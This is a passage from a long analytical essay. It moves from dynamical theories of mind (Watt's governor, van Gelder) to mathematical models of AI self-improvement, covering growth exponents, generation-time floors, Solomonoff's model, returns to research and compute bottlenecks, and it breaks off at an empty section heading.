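Hutson (2021), in *Representation in Dynamical Systems*, adds that because the arms physically push the valve, it is easy to overlook that they also carry information. A quite different mechanism could have passed on the same information, so the governor's job is itself multiply realisable. Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2026), in *When does a control system compute?*, develop this idea by comparing Watt's governor with a digital thermostat, a thermostat with a bending metal coil, and a driver who keeps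 adjusting a car's heater. In all four cases, something works out the difference between the actual and desired states. They conclude that the governor contains a computation but isn't a computer as a whole, because it produces a steadier engine rather than an answer to a problem.

Baltieri and colleagues show that the governor's equations can be rewritten as if it were predicting the angle of its own arms and acting to reduce its errors. They take this as a warning, because virtually any system can be described this way, so the description reveals little about what a mind is. I find it hard to see how the dispute over the word "representation" could affect the pace of AI progress.

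Bechtel is more convincing in that dispute, but van Gelder's point about timing still holds. Whatever we call the angle of the arms, the engine settles only if friction damps their motion quickly enough.

### How much the governor has to do with minds

Eliasmith (1997), in *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind*, questions what the governor, a device that controls a steam engine's speed, can tell us about the brain. Van Gelder gave the governor a role like that of the Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. But the Turing machine is a mathematical object that defines a whole class of systems, and mathematicians have proved which others are equivalent to it. The governor is one physical device, and nobody has a formal way to decide whether a given mind is relevantly similar to it. It is therefore only an analogy, and its properties may not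 carry over to something as complex as a brain.

Eliasmith also argues that van Gelder defines "computation" too narrowly, as only the manipulation of symbols. Researchers who model the mind with networks of simple connected units, loosely based on neurons, also regard their networks as computing. Van Gelder counted such networks as supporting the dynamical view. He also allowed dynamical models of the mind to contain representations, even though he had used the governor as an example of a device without any. Eliasmith argues that these two concessions leave little to distinguish van Gelder's theory from existing work on networks.

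In 1998 van Gelder proposed a more precise definition, under which a system is dynamical to the extent that distances between its states, or between moments in time, make a systematic difference to its behaviour. Raising the governor's arms by one degree closes the valve slightly, whereas changing one character in a computer program may do nothing or make it crash. Chater and Hahn (1998), in *What is the dynamical hypothesis?*, object that his criteria for a dynamical system also fit Turing machines, and that a stricter definition leaves the hypothesis too vague to be interesting. Van Gelder replied that one can assign distances to the states of a Turing machine, but those distances don't help explain what it does.

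By this definition, today's language models fall somewhere in between. Their internal states are long lists of numbers, and a small change in those numbers usually makes a small difference to the output, as with the governor. But they don't depend on timing in the way the governor does. If an operator pauses the chips for an hour between two words, the model still produces the same next word, whereas the engine runs out of control if the governor's arms jam for an hour.

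### Approximating continuous change on a chip

A digital computer can't change continuously, but it can closely approximate continuous change. To simulate the governor, a program takes the current angle and speed, calculates how fast each is changing, updates both for a small time step, and repeats. At a thousand steps a second and about fifty arithmetic operations per step, this takes about 50,000 operations a second, while a top-end AI chip performs roughly 10¹⁵.

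The computing power needed to simulate a brain depends on how closely the program has to follow the brain's timing. Take the earlier figures of 10¹⁴ synapses, each active about once a second, and suppose that updating a synapse takes ten operations. If the program only has to update a synapse when it is active, it needs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or one chip. If it has to update every synapse 10,000 times a second, it needs 10¹⁹, or ten thousand chips that also have to exchange data fast enough to keep up. Nobody knows which level of detail a mind requires. If van Gelder is right that fine timing matters, a faithful copy could need thousands of times more computation than a count of synaptic events suggests.

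Hutson holds that nobody can completely separate a pattern in an analogue system from its material, except by building a physically identical system, but that approximations are possible. For example, a song in the grooves of a record can also be stored on magnetic tape, and for many purposes the small differences don't matter.

Delay matters more for some tasks than for others. A simulated mathematician who runs ten times too slowly can still find the proof, but a simulated goalkeeper at that speed misses the ball. Delay can also make a controller do harm. A digital governor that takes two seconds to calculate sets the valve for the speed the engine had two seconds ago, which may push the engine further from the right speed.

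A functionalist can accept this by including durations in the pattern. Pain would then be a state that leads to a withdrawn hand within a fraction of a second, and any material fast enough could realise it. Van Gelder's argument therefore counts more against theories that leave out time than against multiple realisability.

### Landgrebe and Smith's impossibility argument

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, make the much stronger claim that a machine as intelligent as a human is mathematically impossible. They argue that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamical system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can model such a system well enough to run it on a computer.

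Landgrebe and Smith describe the brain as a complex system, meaning that its many parts change how they interact over time, energy constantly flows through it, and it keeps entering states that its past doesn't represent. They conclude that scientists can't write down and solve equations for such a system. They also conclude that scientists can't train an accurate model of it on data, because any sample of its past behaviour leaves out what it will do next.

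The mathematics of chaos lends this some support. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every second, making a measurement a million times more accurate extends a reliable forecast by only about twenty seconds, because doubling twenty times multiplies an error by about a million. Predicting exactly what a particular person will think next week may well be impossible.

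But a copy of a mind could be intelligent without predicting what the original will do. Two weather simulations that start with tiny differences will soon put storms in different places, yet both can produce realistic storms. An artificial brain might likewise depart from the original person's train of thought within seconds and go on thinking just as well. The limits on prediction don't establish that the errors in any model would destroy its intelligence, which is what Landgrebe and Smith need to show.

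### Copying a mind and matching its results

Their conclusion also requires that a machine can equal human intelligence only by modelling the system that produces it. Transferring a particular person's mind to a computer does require such a model, but an AI company just needs a system that does the work, by whatever means.

AlphaFold shows that a system can predict the result of a physical process without reproducing the process. A protein folds as thousands of atoms push and pull on one another, surrounded by moving water. AlphaFold predicts the final shape without calculating those movements.

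Language models have done something similar with much of human intellectual work. Anthropic didn't have to model a programmer's brain to build the model that could complete twelve-hour software tasks. Landgrebe and Smith had also argued that machines would not master human language. Within a few years of their book, language models could hold long conversations and carry out complicated written instructions. The forecast was wrong if mastery means being able to use a language, but performance on tasks can't settle the question if mastery means understanding words through a body and a life, as people do.

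Landgrebe and Smith can reply that software is a favourable case because a program either passes its tests or fails them. They never denied that machines could beat people at narrow tasks, and they would expect AI to struggle where situations keep changing and nobody can collect representative examples. That prediction is reasonable, but it is far from a proof of impossibility, and the stronger claim becomes harder to defend each time AI learns a new kind of work without a model of the brain.

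### What this means for the pace of AI progress

Van Gelder limited the dynamical hypothesis to people and other animals, and took no position on whether digital computers could think. Someone can therefore accept the hypothesis and still expect AI to improve very quickly. Even if every thinking machine had to be a continuous dynamical system, engineers might build one from parts faster than neurons. A governor's stability depends on how two durations compare, so a stable governor stays stable if both become ten times shorter. If the arms' natural swing under gravity also becomes ten times quicker, the whole system behaves the same way, ten times faster.

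Speeding up only part of a system causes difficulties. Kelly, for example, objects that even very fast thinkers would have to wait for living cells. These thinkers would wait just as long whether their minds were sets of coupled quantities or lists of symbols.

A computational theory of mind doesn't imply fast progress either. Suppose intelligence is a computation that any hardware can run, and that training a model takes 10²⁶ operations. One chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 3,000 years. Ten thousand such chips would need about four months if they could all work at full speed. The computation is the same in both cases, so the theory of mind can't explain the difference.

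Horsman and colleagues caution against treating the controller as the most important part of a control system just because it computes. A thermostat can't warm a house without a heater to produce the heat. Intelligence may have a similar role in an AI laboratory, choosing the experiments that the chips run. Better choices could still speed up research a great deal, but how much depends on the laboratory, not on what a mind is made of.

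The claim that a mind is a dynamical system is separate from the claim that AI progress is one. A mind could be an ordinary digital program even if the industry that improves such programs is full of feedback and delay, with training runs that take months and factories that take years to build. Estimating how fast that industry can move requires equations for its own quantities and the time each step takes, just as describing Watt's engine required equations for its arms and flywheel.

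## Mathematical models of self-improvement that takes time

Researchers usually model self-improving AI with a single equation in which the speed of progress depends on how capable AI already is. In most of these models, each improvement helps with further research immediately. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* works out what changes if each round of improvement takes time, as training a model or building a chip does.

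### The growth exponent

The usual equation is

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is a measure of ability, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, k is a constant, and A^p means A raised to the power p. The growth exponent p determines how strongly ability feeds back into progress. If p is 0, more capable AI doesn't help, and A rises by the same amount each year. If p is 1, doubling A doubles the speed of progress, and if p is 2, doubling A quadruples it. (Ord writes this exponent as r, the letter Davidson uses for the returns ratio.)

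Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year. With p = ½, A reaches 36 after ten years. With p = 1, growth is exponential and A reaches about 22,000 in the same time. With p = 2, the solution is A = 1/(1 − t), where t is the time in years. A reaches 2 after six months, 10 after about eleven months, and 100 with less than four days of the year left. It passes every finite level before the year ends, so the growth is singular.

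The time each doubling of A takes shows why. With p = 1, every doubling takes the same time. With p = ½, each takes 41 percent longer than the one before. With p = 2, each takes half as long as the one before, so the doublings take ½ year, ¼ year, ⅛ year and so on, and infinitely many fit into one year.

Fairly ordinary assumptions lead to such growth. Moravec (1999), a robotics researcher, assumed in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers by a fixed factor, as a better circuit or sorting method might. If people produce knowledge at a steady pace, computers speed up exponentially. If computers produce the knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed V, then dV/dt is proportional to V², the equation with p = 2. Moravec thought this too optimistic because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete.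 But growth remained singular when he assumed only that the power of each computer and the number of computers both rise in proportion to knowledge.

Moravec was surprised that an exponent of 2 gave a singularity, and found in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) that any exponent p above 1 gives one. With the starting values above, A becomes infinite in year 10 if p is 1.1, and in year 100 if p is 1.01.

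Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. They expect the equation to stop fitting before then, though it may still be useful. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, points out that theories of gravity also produce infinities, which mark where those theories stop applying. He argues that a growth model's plausibility depends more on how well it fits before that point than on whether it produces an infinity.

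Economists have a way to derive p. In 1995 Charles Jones proposed the equation dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β), where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is positive, because ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. If the number of researchers stays fixed, technology then grows more slowly than exponentially.

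AI changes this if A is the efficiency of the software and AI systems are the researchers. When the systems become twice as efficient, a laboratory with a fixed amount of compute C can run twice as many, so L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives p = 1 + λ − β. For example, if λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, p is 1.2 and growth is singular. In general, p is above 1 when λ is larger than β, which in these models is also when Davidson's returns ratio is above 1.

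Ord notes that this describes an explosion of efficiency, or of the amount of AI labour, since the AI researchers become cheaper to run but no more intelligent. He regards it as a rough lower bound, because laboratories could also use the labour to make AI more intelligent.

### Growth that outruns every exponential but is never infinite

In the equation with A^p, any growth that outruns every exponential is singular. Ord shows that this comes from the choice of equation. Consider instead

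dA/dt = kA log A

The relative growth rate, k log A, rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. If A starts at 10 and k is chosen so that log A doubles each year, A is 100 after one year, 10,000 after two, 100 million after three and 10¹⁶ after four. After ten years A is a 1 followed by 1,024 zeros, and it remains finite at every later date.

If dA/dt = f(A), a small rise dA takes a time dA/f(A). Growth is singular if f(A) stays positive and the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level to infinity, which is the total time A takes to rise that far, is finite. If f(A) = A log A, successive doublings take times roughly proportional to 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. Their sum has no limit, because ⅓ and ¼ add up to more than ½, as do the next four terms, the eight after that, and so on, so growth is not singular. If f(A) = A(log A)², the times shrink roughly as 1, ¼, ⅑ and so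 on. Their sum is finite, so growth is singular.

| dA/dt is proportional to | Successive doublings of A | Growth | Singular? |
|---|---|---|---|
| √A | each takes 41 percent longer | quadratic | no |
| A | all take the same time | exponential | no |
| A log A | shrink roughly as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ | doubly exponential | no |
| A (log A)² | shrink roughly as 1, ¼, ⅑, 1/16 | faster still | yes |
| A² | each takes half as long | hyperbolic | yes |

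The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave a reason to expect A log A in a discussion that Sandberg quotes. He argued that the internet's value to each user rises with the logarithm of the number of users, so its total value grows as n log n. Ord gives a similar example, in which A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with log A because they learn a little from one another. But if the researchers also duplicate some work, or if ideas get harder to find, growth could easily fall outside this narrow range. Ord would treat A log A as an interesting but minor case if improvements took effect at once.

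### Adding the time each round takes

When a microphone picks up the sound of its own loudspeaker, the volume rises in steps because the sound has to reach the microphone before the speaker can amplify it again. If the two are 30 metres apart, each step takes about a tenth of a second. An equation that ignores such short steps works well enough, but in AI development the steps can last months or years.

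To include them, let A(n) be ability after n rounds, and let each round add an amount that depends on the ability at its start:

A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n))

Round n lasts T(n), the generation time. Suppose every round lasts a year and f(A) = A², the rule that made A infinite within a year in the continuous model. Starting from 1, A reaches 2 after one year, 6 after two, 42 after three, 1,806 after four and 3,263,442 after five. A grows very fast but never becomes infinite.

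Ord proves that growth is singular if and only if the times T(n) add up to a finite total and the gains add up without bound.

If the rounds' times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite on that date. If the total gain is bounded, there is some level that A never passes, however many rounds take place. So both conditions are necessary. Suppose both hold, and the times add up to, say, four years. For any finite level, some round takes A past it for good, and that round ends before year four because infinitely many more rounds must follow it within the four years. A therefore passes every finite level before year four.

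Ord calls the requirement on the times the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time. If the times don't meet it, larger gains can't make growth singular. For example, if rounds last 1 year, ½ year, ⅓ year and so on, their total has no limit, so growth isn't singular even if each round multiplies A by 2^A. But if round n lasts 1/n^1.01 years, the total is finite, and growth is singular even if round n adds only 1/n to A.

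These two cases also show that "singular" implies little about speed. If both start at A = 1, then after four rounds, which take a little over two years, A has 620 digits in the first case and is about 3 in the second. After a hundred years, A has reached only about 517 in the second case, but it becomes infinite seven months later.

A falling doubling time is therefore not enough for singular growth. When f(A) = A² and each round takes a year, the fifth round multiplies A by 1,807, an average of one doubling every 34 days. The sixth multiplies it by more than three million, or one doubling every 17 days. The doubling time tends to zero even though each round still takes a year.

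Rounds of improvement overlap in laboratories, since researchers keep improving methods while a model trains. Ord's second version of the model fits this overlap better. In it, the speed of progress depends on what ability, A, was a time T earlier. If T is fixed, singular growth is still impossible. Progress during the first period of length T depends only on earlier values of A, which were finite, so A is still finite when the period ends. The same reasoning applies to every later period.

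### Solomonoff's model, with and without a floor

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published an early model of such a feedback loop in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years, and that it would fall faster in proportion to the number of computer scientists. In his model, once machines can do computer science research, money spent on them enlarges the research community, which makes the next machines cheaper.

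The date at which his equations reach infinity depends on spending. If each year's budget could buy, at the starting price, machines equal to the whole human community of computer scientists, the equations reach infinity after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations fail near that date, but thought a hundredfold increase very likely within the 11 years. He also saw that computing had become cheaper only because engineers kept inventing radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He wrote that expecting more such technologies, beyond those already in sight, rested only on faith based on past performance.

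Ord simplifies the model to a series of doublings. Suppose AI does all the research needed to double the speed of computers, and the first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. The times add up to four years, so speed becomes infinite at year four.

Now suppose no doubling can take less than three months, because engineers need at least that long to make and install new chips. The first four doublings take 2, 1, ½ and ¼ years, as before, and speed is 16 times its starting value after 3.75 years. The fifth would have taken six and a half weeks but now takes three months. At year four, when speed becomes infinite in the original model, it has risen only 32-fold. It then grows 16-fold each year, reaching 512 times its starting value at year five.

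If every round took at least a year, growth would slow much more. Speed would be 8 times its starting level at year four and 16 times at year five, and would reach 512 times only at year ten. Both versions eventually grow exponentially and neither is singular, but the length of the shortest possible round still makes a great practical difference.

### How long real rounds take

The feedback loops in AI development differ in length. According to Ord, a model can take only seconds to redesign its scaffold, the program that gives it instructions, tools and a record of its work. Developing better pretraining methods takes months. Developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that uses light to print the finest features on today's chips, could take decades.

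In the fastest loop, a model improves its scaffold every few seconds and gets through millions of rounds a year. Ord thinks this loop would soon run out of improvements, because the scaffold is only a small part of what makes AI good at research. If the weights never change, better instructions and tools can do only so much. In terms of the theorem, each round is short, but the total gain is bounded.

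Training new weights takes longer, but AI can shorten that too. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains that when methods become twice as efficient, a laboratory can train either a better model in the same time or an equally good model in half the time. Under Forethought's central assumptions, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. Halving training time as well takes a sixth doubling, so retraining makes the acceleration about 20 percent slower.

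The delay is longer if AI takes over the research suddenly, while training runs are still long. One of Forethought's calculations assumes that AI has just automated all AI research, that software initially progresses about ten times as fast as in 2025, and that the pace doubles with every three doublings of software efficiency. If every improvement takes effect immediately, efficiency becomes infinite in about 5 months. If the laboratory has to retrain, this takes about 16 months when training runs initially last 100 days, and about 10 months when they initially last 30. Forethought presents these results as rough. Efficiency becomes infinite only because the model lets retraining get faster without limit, whereas Ord expects training times to reach some minimum.

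Rounds could even get longer. A survey of research on self-improving AI, *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), warns that a large gain in one generation doesn't necessarily shorten the next, and that checking improvements may take more resources over time. Testing whether a model is reliable over a week of work may take a week. Ord recommends that laboratories measure their generation times, and suggests that regulators could require them to report the figures for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

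### Four phases

Ord expects growth to go through four phases if each round of improvement takes some minimum time and ability has an upper limit. At first, people do the research and ability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI does more of the work, rounds get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once rounds reach their minimum length, growth is exponential again, but much faster than in the first phase. Finally, ability levels off as it nears its limit.

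In a numerical example of the middle phases, each round multiplies A by 1.5. The first round takes a year, and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the last, until rounds reach a minimum of three months. They reach it after nearly eight years, when A has risen about 290-fold and is growing fivefold a year, compared with 1.5-fold at the start. By year ten, A has risen about 11,000-fold, whereas without the minimum it would have become infinite.

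This sequence assumes that each round keeps multiplying A by the same factor. If each round at the floor instead adds a fixed amount, A grows linearly in the third phase.

The ceiling may be well below perfect intelligence. Training data might lack what a model needs for certain skills, or neural networks might be a poor design compared with one that nobody has found. Ord infers that two intelligence explosions could stop at different levels, so the resulting AI might not be close to an ideal reasoner.

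### What A measures

All these results concern a number A, and nobody knows how to assign such a number to intelligence. The choice of scale matters as much as the choice of test. In chess, a lead of 400 Elo points means odds of about ten to one. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating grows linearly, but its odds against a player of fixed strength grow exponentially, rising tenfold each decade. Ord sees no clear reason to call either scale the right one. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), following the AI theorist Marcus Hutter, had already noted that growth can look exponential on one measure of intelligence and linear on another.

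This affects a common argument against an intelligence explosion. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the philosopher David Thorstad's paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* cites research that found linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction from exponentially better hardware. It treats this as evidence that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. For chess, that conclusion depends on measuring gains in ratings instead of odds. The other fields need separate examination because some, such as weather prediction, don't use Elo ratings.

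The choice of scale can therefore affect whether growth is faster than exponential, but usually not whether it is singular. If A passes every finite level by a certain date, so does log A, though log A grows much more slowly.

The exception is a pair of measures of which only one can go to infinity. A system that makes a mistake in 10 percent of the hours it works runs for an average of ten hours between mistakes. If the error rate falls to 1 percent, the average is 100 hours, and at 0.1 percent it is 1,000. If the system then stops making mistakes, the average becomes infinite, but its success rate rises only from 99.9 to 100 percent. Ord argues that time horizons, the task lengths that the research organisation METR measures, are similar. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks like those in METR's test, but the system might still lack creativity or the ability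 to learn on the job.

Efficiency is a doubtful measure of general ability for a different reason. Laboratories have made much of their recent progress on problems whose answers a program can check. Even unlimited compute might not produce a system that excels at problems whose answers nobody can score. A model in which efficiency goes to infinity could therefore predict efficiency correctly and still mislead about general ability.

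Measurements of past growth also cannot establish whether growth will be singular. Suppose a measure of ability, A, grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. An analyst who assumed the equation with A^p would conclude that p is above 1 and that A will become infinite at a finite date. But if the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, A grows about 310-fold in a year and is finite at every date. Ord still counts an exponent above 1 over the measurable range as some evidence for an explosion. He would also look at whether the exponent is changing and how short rounds can become.

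When p is close to 1, even precise data would hardly help show whether growth will reach infinity in a finite time. With k at 1 per year, a thousandfold rise takes about 7.2 years if p is 0.99, 6.9 years if it is 1 and 6.7 years if it is 1.01. Only the curve with p at 1.01 reaches infinity, nearly a century later. Errors in measuring AI ability are far larger than the differences between these curves.

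### Whether it matters that growth is not singular

One can object that the distinction hardly matters, since nobody expects AI to become infinitely capable. If ability rises a millionfold before rounds stop getting shorter, people will face much the same situation whether or not the curve was heading for infinity. Davidson and a co-author make a similar argument in a paper presented in the forum post *rebooting the singularity*. They distinguish a weak hypothesis about rapid progress from a strong one, and argue that the weak one has much better support and is nearly as worrying for safety.

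A floor can matter sooner than the objection implies. In Solomonoff's example, a millionfold rise in speed on the original curve requires the twentieth doubling to take about two minutes. With a floor of one week, the curve fits for seven doublings, a 128-fold rise, and with a floor of three months it fits for four. Software that rewrites a scaffold may finish a round in two minutes, but nobody has shown how to train a leading model that quickly, let alone build a factory. Predictions of when AI will reach some very high level are therefore likely to be too early if they use the singular curve.

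But the objection is right about danger, because growth can cover many orders of magnitude without a singularity, so a floor alone doesn't make it slow or safe. With the three-month floor, speed in Solomonoff's example rises about 540-million-fold by year ten. This assumes that each round still doubles speed, which may well stop being true as improvements get harder to find.

The theorem also supports the physical view less than it may seem to. It shows that if rounds have a minimum length, no amount of cleverness within each round can produce singular growth. But cleverness can still make finite growth arbitrarily fast, as when f(A) = A² took ability past three million in five one-year rounds. We can't determine how much ability rises per round, or how long a round takes, from mathematics alone.

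In a podcast interview with Rob Wiblin, recorded in July 2026, Ord said that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, but he doesn't conclude that it would be safe. If AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress. Anthropic's models took two years to advance from four-minute to twelve-hour software tasks; at that speed, they would have taken about ten weeks. Ord expects that such a speedup would leave safety researchers and the rest of society less time to respond to each new system, and would turn a lead of a few months over a rival into a much larger gap in ability.

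## Models in which thinking needs chips, power and experiments

The equation dA/dt = kA^p combines the inputs to research into k and p. A model has to represent those inputs separately to show whether a shortage of chips would hold AI back. The simplest models of this kind keep the number of chips fixed and let AI improve only its own software. Others add experiments, which also need chips, and some add the factories and power stations needed to expand the supply of chips.

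### Software that improves itself on a fixed stock of chips

In the software-only model, AI has taken over all AI research and the laboratory gets no new chips. Labour then equals compute multiplied by efficiency, as in the AI version of Jones's equation. Progress speeds up only if labour grows fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with AI researchers that each write one paper a month. The laboratory starts with one researcher and needs two papers to double its efficiency, which takes two months. It can then run two researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers, it takes three months, and if the one after that needs 18, four researchers take four and a half months, so progress slows. But if the second doubling needs only three papers and the third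 four and a half, they take 1.5 months and about 1.1 months. If this pattern continued forever, the doubling times would add up to eight months, at which point efficiency would become infinite.

The returns ratio *r* sums this up in one number. Forethought defines it as the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If research and efficiency both grow steadily, this equals the ratio of their growth rates, which is how Davidson uses the term. The growth exponent *p* is a different number, although the two pass 1 together:

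| Each doubling needs | r | p | Time for successive doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times the research of the last | 0.63 | 0.42 | 2, 3, 4.5 months |
| twice the research of the last | 1 | 1 | 2, 2, 2 months |
| 1.5 times the research of the last | 1.71 | 1.42 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 months |

The general relationship follows from Jones's equation. With fixed compute and fully automated research, p = 1 + λ − β, where λ measures how well researchers work in parallel and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. The returns ratio is r = λ/β, so

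p = 1 + β(r − 1)

Since β is positive, *p* is above 1 exactly when *r* is. The table assumes that λ is 1, which means that parallel researchers duplicate no work. In the earlier example, with λ at 0.7, β at 0.5 and *p* at 1.2, *r* is 1.4. The two can also differ widely, since with β at 0.1, the same *p* of 1.2 corresponds to an *r* of 3.

Nobody can yet measure *r* for fully automated AI research, so Forethought starts with estimates from fields where people did the research. Epoch AI's central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for reducing the data reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. The plausible range for image recognition alone is 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought then makes two adjustments that are large enough to change the conclusion. It raises its best guess to between 1 and 4 because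 these figures leave out new abilities and improvements made after training, then lowers it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of chips for experiments.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60 percent chance that progress at first accelerates. They also assume that automating research immediately makes software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8, and that efficiency eventually reaches a ceiling. Software improvements produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year in about 60 percent of their simulations, and more than ten years of progress in about 20 percent.

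These results depend heavily on the initial jump in the pace of software progress. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so an eightfold speedup in software progress alone would produce about four years of ordinary AI progress in one year, even if the pace then stayed constant. They estimate the size of the jump from surveys of researchers, a simple formula and a list of things automated researchers could do, and they have little confidence in the exact numbers.

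Efficiency can also rise quickly for a year when *r* is low. Suppose it first doubles in a month. If *r* is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency rises about 30-fold within the year. If *r* is 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite in less than three months. Both calculations ignore the generation time, which would limit how short the doublings could get.

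### When AI can do only part of the research

In the software-only model, enough weaker AI researchers can replace any stronger one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore distinguishes greater capability, which lets AI do a larger share of research tasks, from greater efficiency, which lets each chip do more of the tasks AI can already do.

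Suppose a laboratory has 100 human researchers and AI can do half of the tasks. If the tasks depend on one another fairly strongly, unlimited AI labour makes the laboratory only as productive as 400 researchers, because people still have to do the other half. (This assumes an elasticity of substitution, explained below, of 0.5.) Once AI can do 90 percent of the tasks, the limit rises to 10,000. But if AI can do 99 percent and the laboratory has only enough compute for AI to do the work of 200 researchers, it has the equivalent of 300 researchers. Both the share of tasks AI can do and the compute available to run it therefore have to grow quickly, since neither makes up for the other.

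Using recent trends, Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (range 0.45 to 2.52). Both have to exceed 1 for an explosion, which happens in 49 percent of the simulations. Efficiency has the lower return in 80 percent of simulations. There are no explosions in the fifth of simulations where efficiency grows slowest, compared with 85 percent in the fifth where it grows fastest. So even in a model without experiments, the outcome depends mainly on how much work AI can get out of each chip. Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs the AI researchers and leaves the compute for their experiments to future work.

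### Experiments as a second input

Davidson and Houlden include experiments by multiplying labour raised to a power α by experimental compute raised to the power 1 − α, as in the formula from Greenblatt. With experimental compute fixed, the returns ratio becomes *r* = λα/β, and the exponent becomes *p* = 1 + λα − β. In the example with λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, setting α to 0.6 lowers *r* from 1.4 to 0.84 and *p* from 1.2 to 0.92. This turns an explosion into a fizzle, even though adding labour always speeds up progress.

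How much extra labour helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between labour and compute. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use σ percent more compute per researcher. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. The table gives the output of a laboratory whose labour grows while its research compute stays fixed. The two inputs are weighted equally, and output starts at 1.

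| σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

σ is exactly 1 in the formula that multiplies powers of labour and compute. Researchers at Epoch AI argue that a lower value is likely, because complements are common elsewhere in the economy. Forethought quotes their example, an estimate of 0.7 for US manufacturing. If labour and compute have equal weights, a σ of 0.7 means that unlimited labour makes research only about five times as fast.

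But the same formula implies that unlimited compute would make a fixed staff only five times as productive. For a laboratory with only pocket calculators, it would imply that modern chips could speed up AI research at most fivefold, which is absurd. A σ of 0.7 may describe small changes around today's balance of compute and staff, but it can't hold over the enormous range an intelligence explosion would cover.

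### Two estimates with opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research itself. They collected 27 observations, one per company per year, of staff, wages, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over this period, so they could see how strongly the companies shifted towards it.

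In their basic model, σ is 2.58, so chips and researchers easily replace each other. In their other model, progress depends on how many experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its largest models, and the estimate of σ is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

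Whether compute has become cheaper or more expensive depends on which of the two models is used. Suppose the price of each operation halves while the largest AI models become ten times bigger, so that a full-size experiment costs five times as much. If the laboratory spends a growing share of its budget on compute, the basic model treats this as a switch to a cheaper input, which suggests substitutes, whereas the other model treats it as higher spending on a more expensive input, which suggests complements.

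The choice between them strongly affects whether an explosion happens. Whitfill and Wu find that if σ is above 1, software progress with fixed chips becomes explosive when λ exceeds β, as in the software-only model. If σ is below 1, progress becomes explosive only when β is negative, meaning that each improvement makes the next one easier to find. Even a fixed team of human researchers would then set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

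Their data can't settle the choice. From a single report on how OpenAI divided its spending in 2024, they assumed that research compute was a third of training compute at every company in every year. That assumption makes the number of full-size experiments constant, a serious weakness in a study of how that number responds to prices. Staff figures include people who do no research, and many wages come from job advertisements. Both authors later co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which describes these findings as inconclusive.

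Even with better data, it would still be unclear what counts as an experiment. Suppose new methods halve the compute needed to train a model of any given ability, so that chips that used to run 100 experiments can now run 200. If those experiments are as informative as before, experiments double along with AI labour, and research output doubles whatever σ is. But if a laboratory can learn only from models that use as many operations as its largest, it still gets 100 experiments, and compute becomes a bottleneck when σ is low.

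### Bottlenecks that appear later

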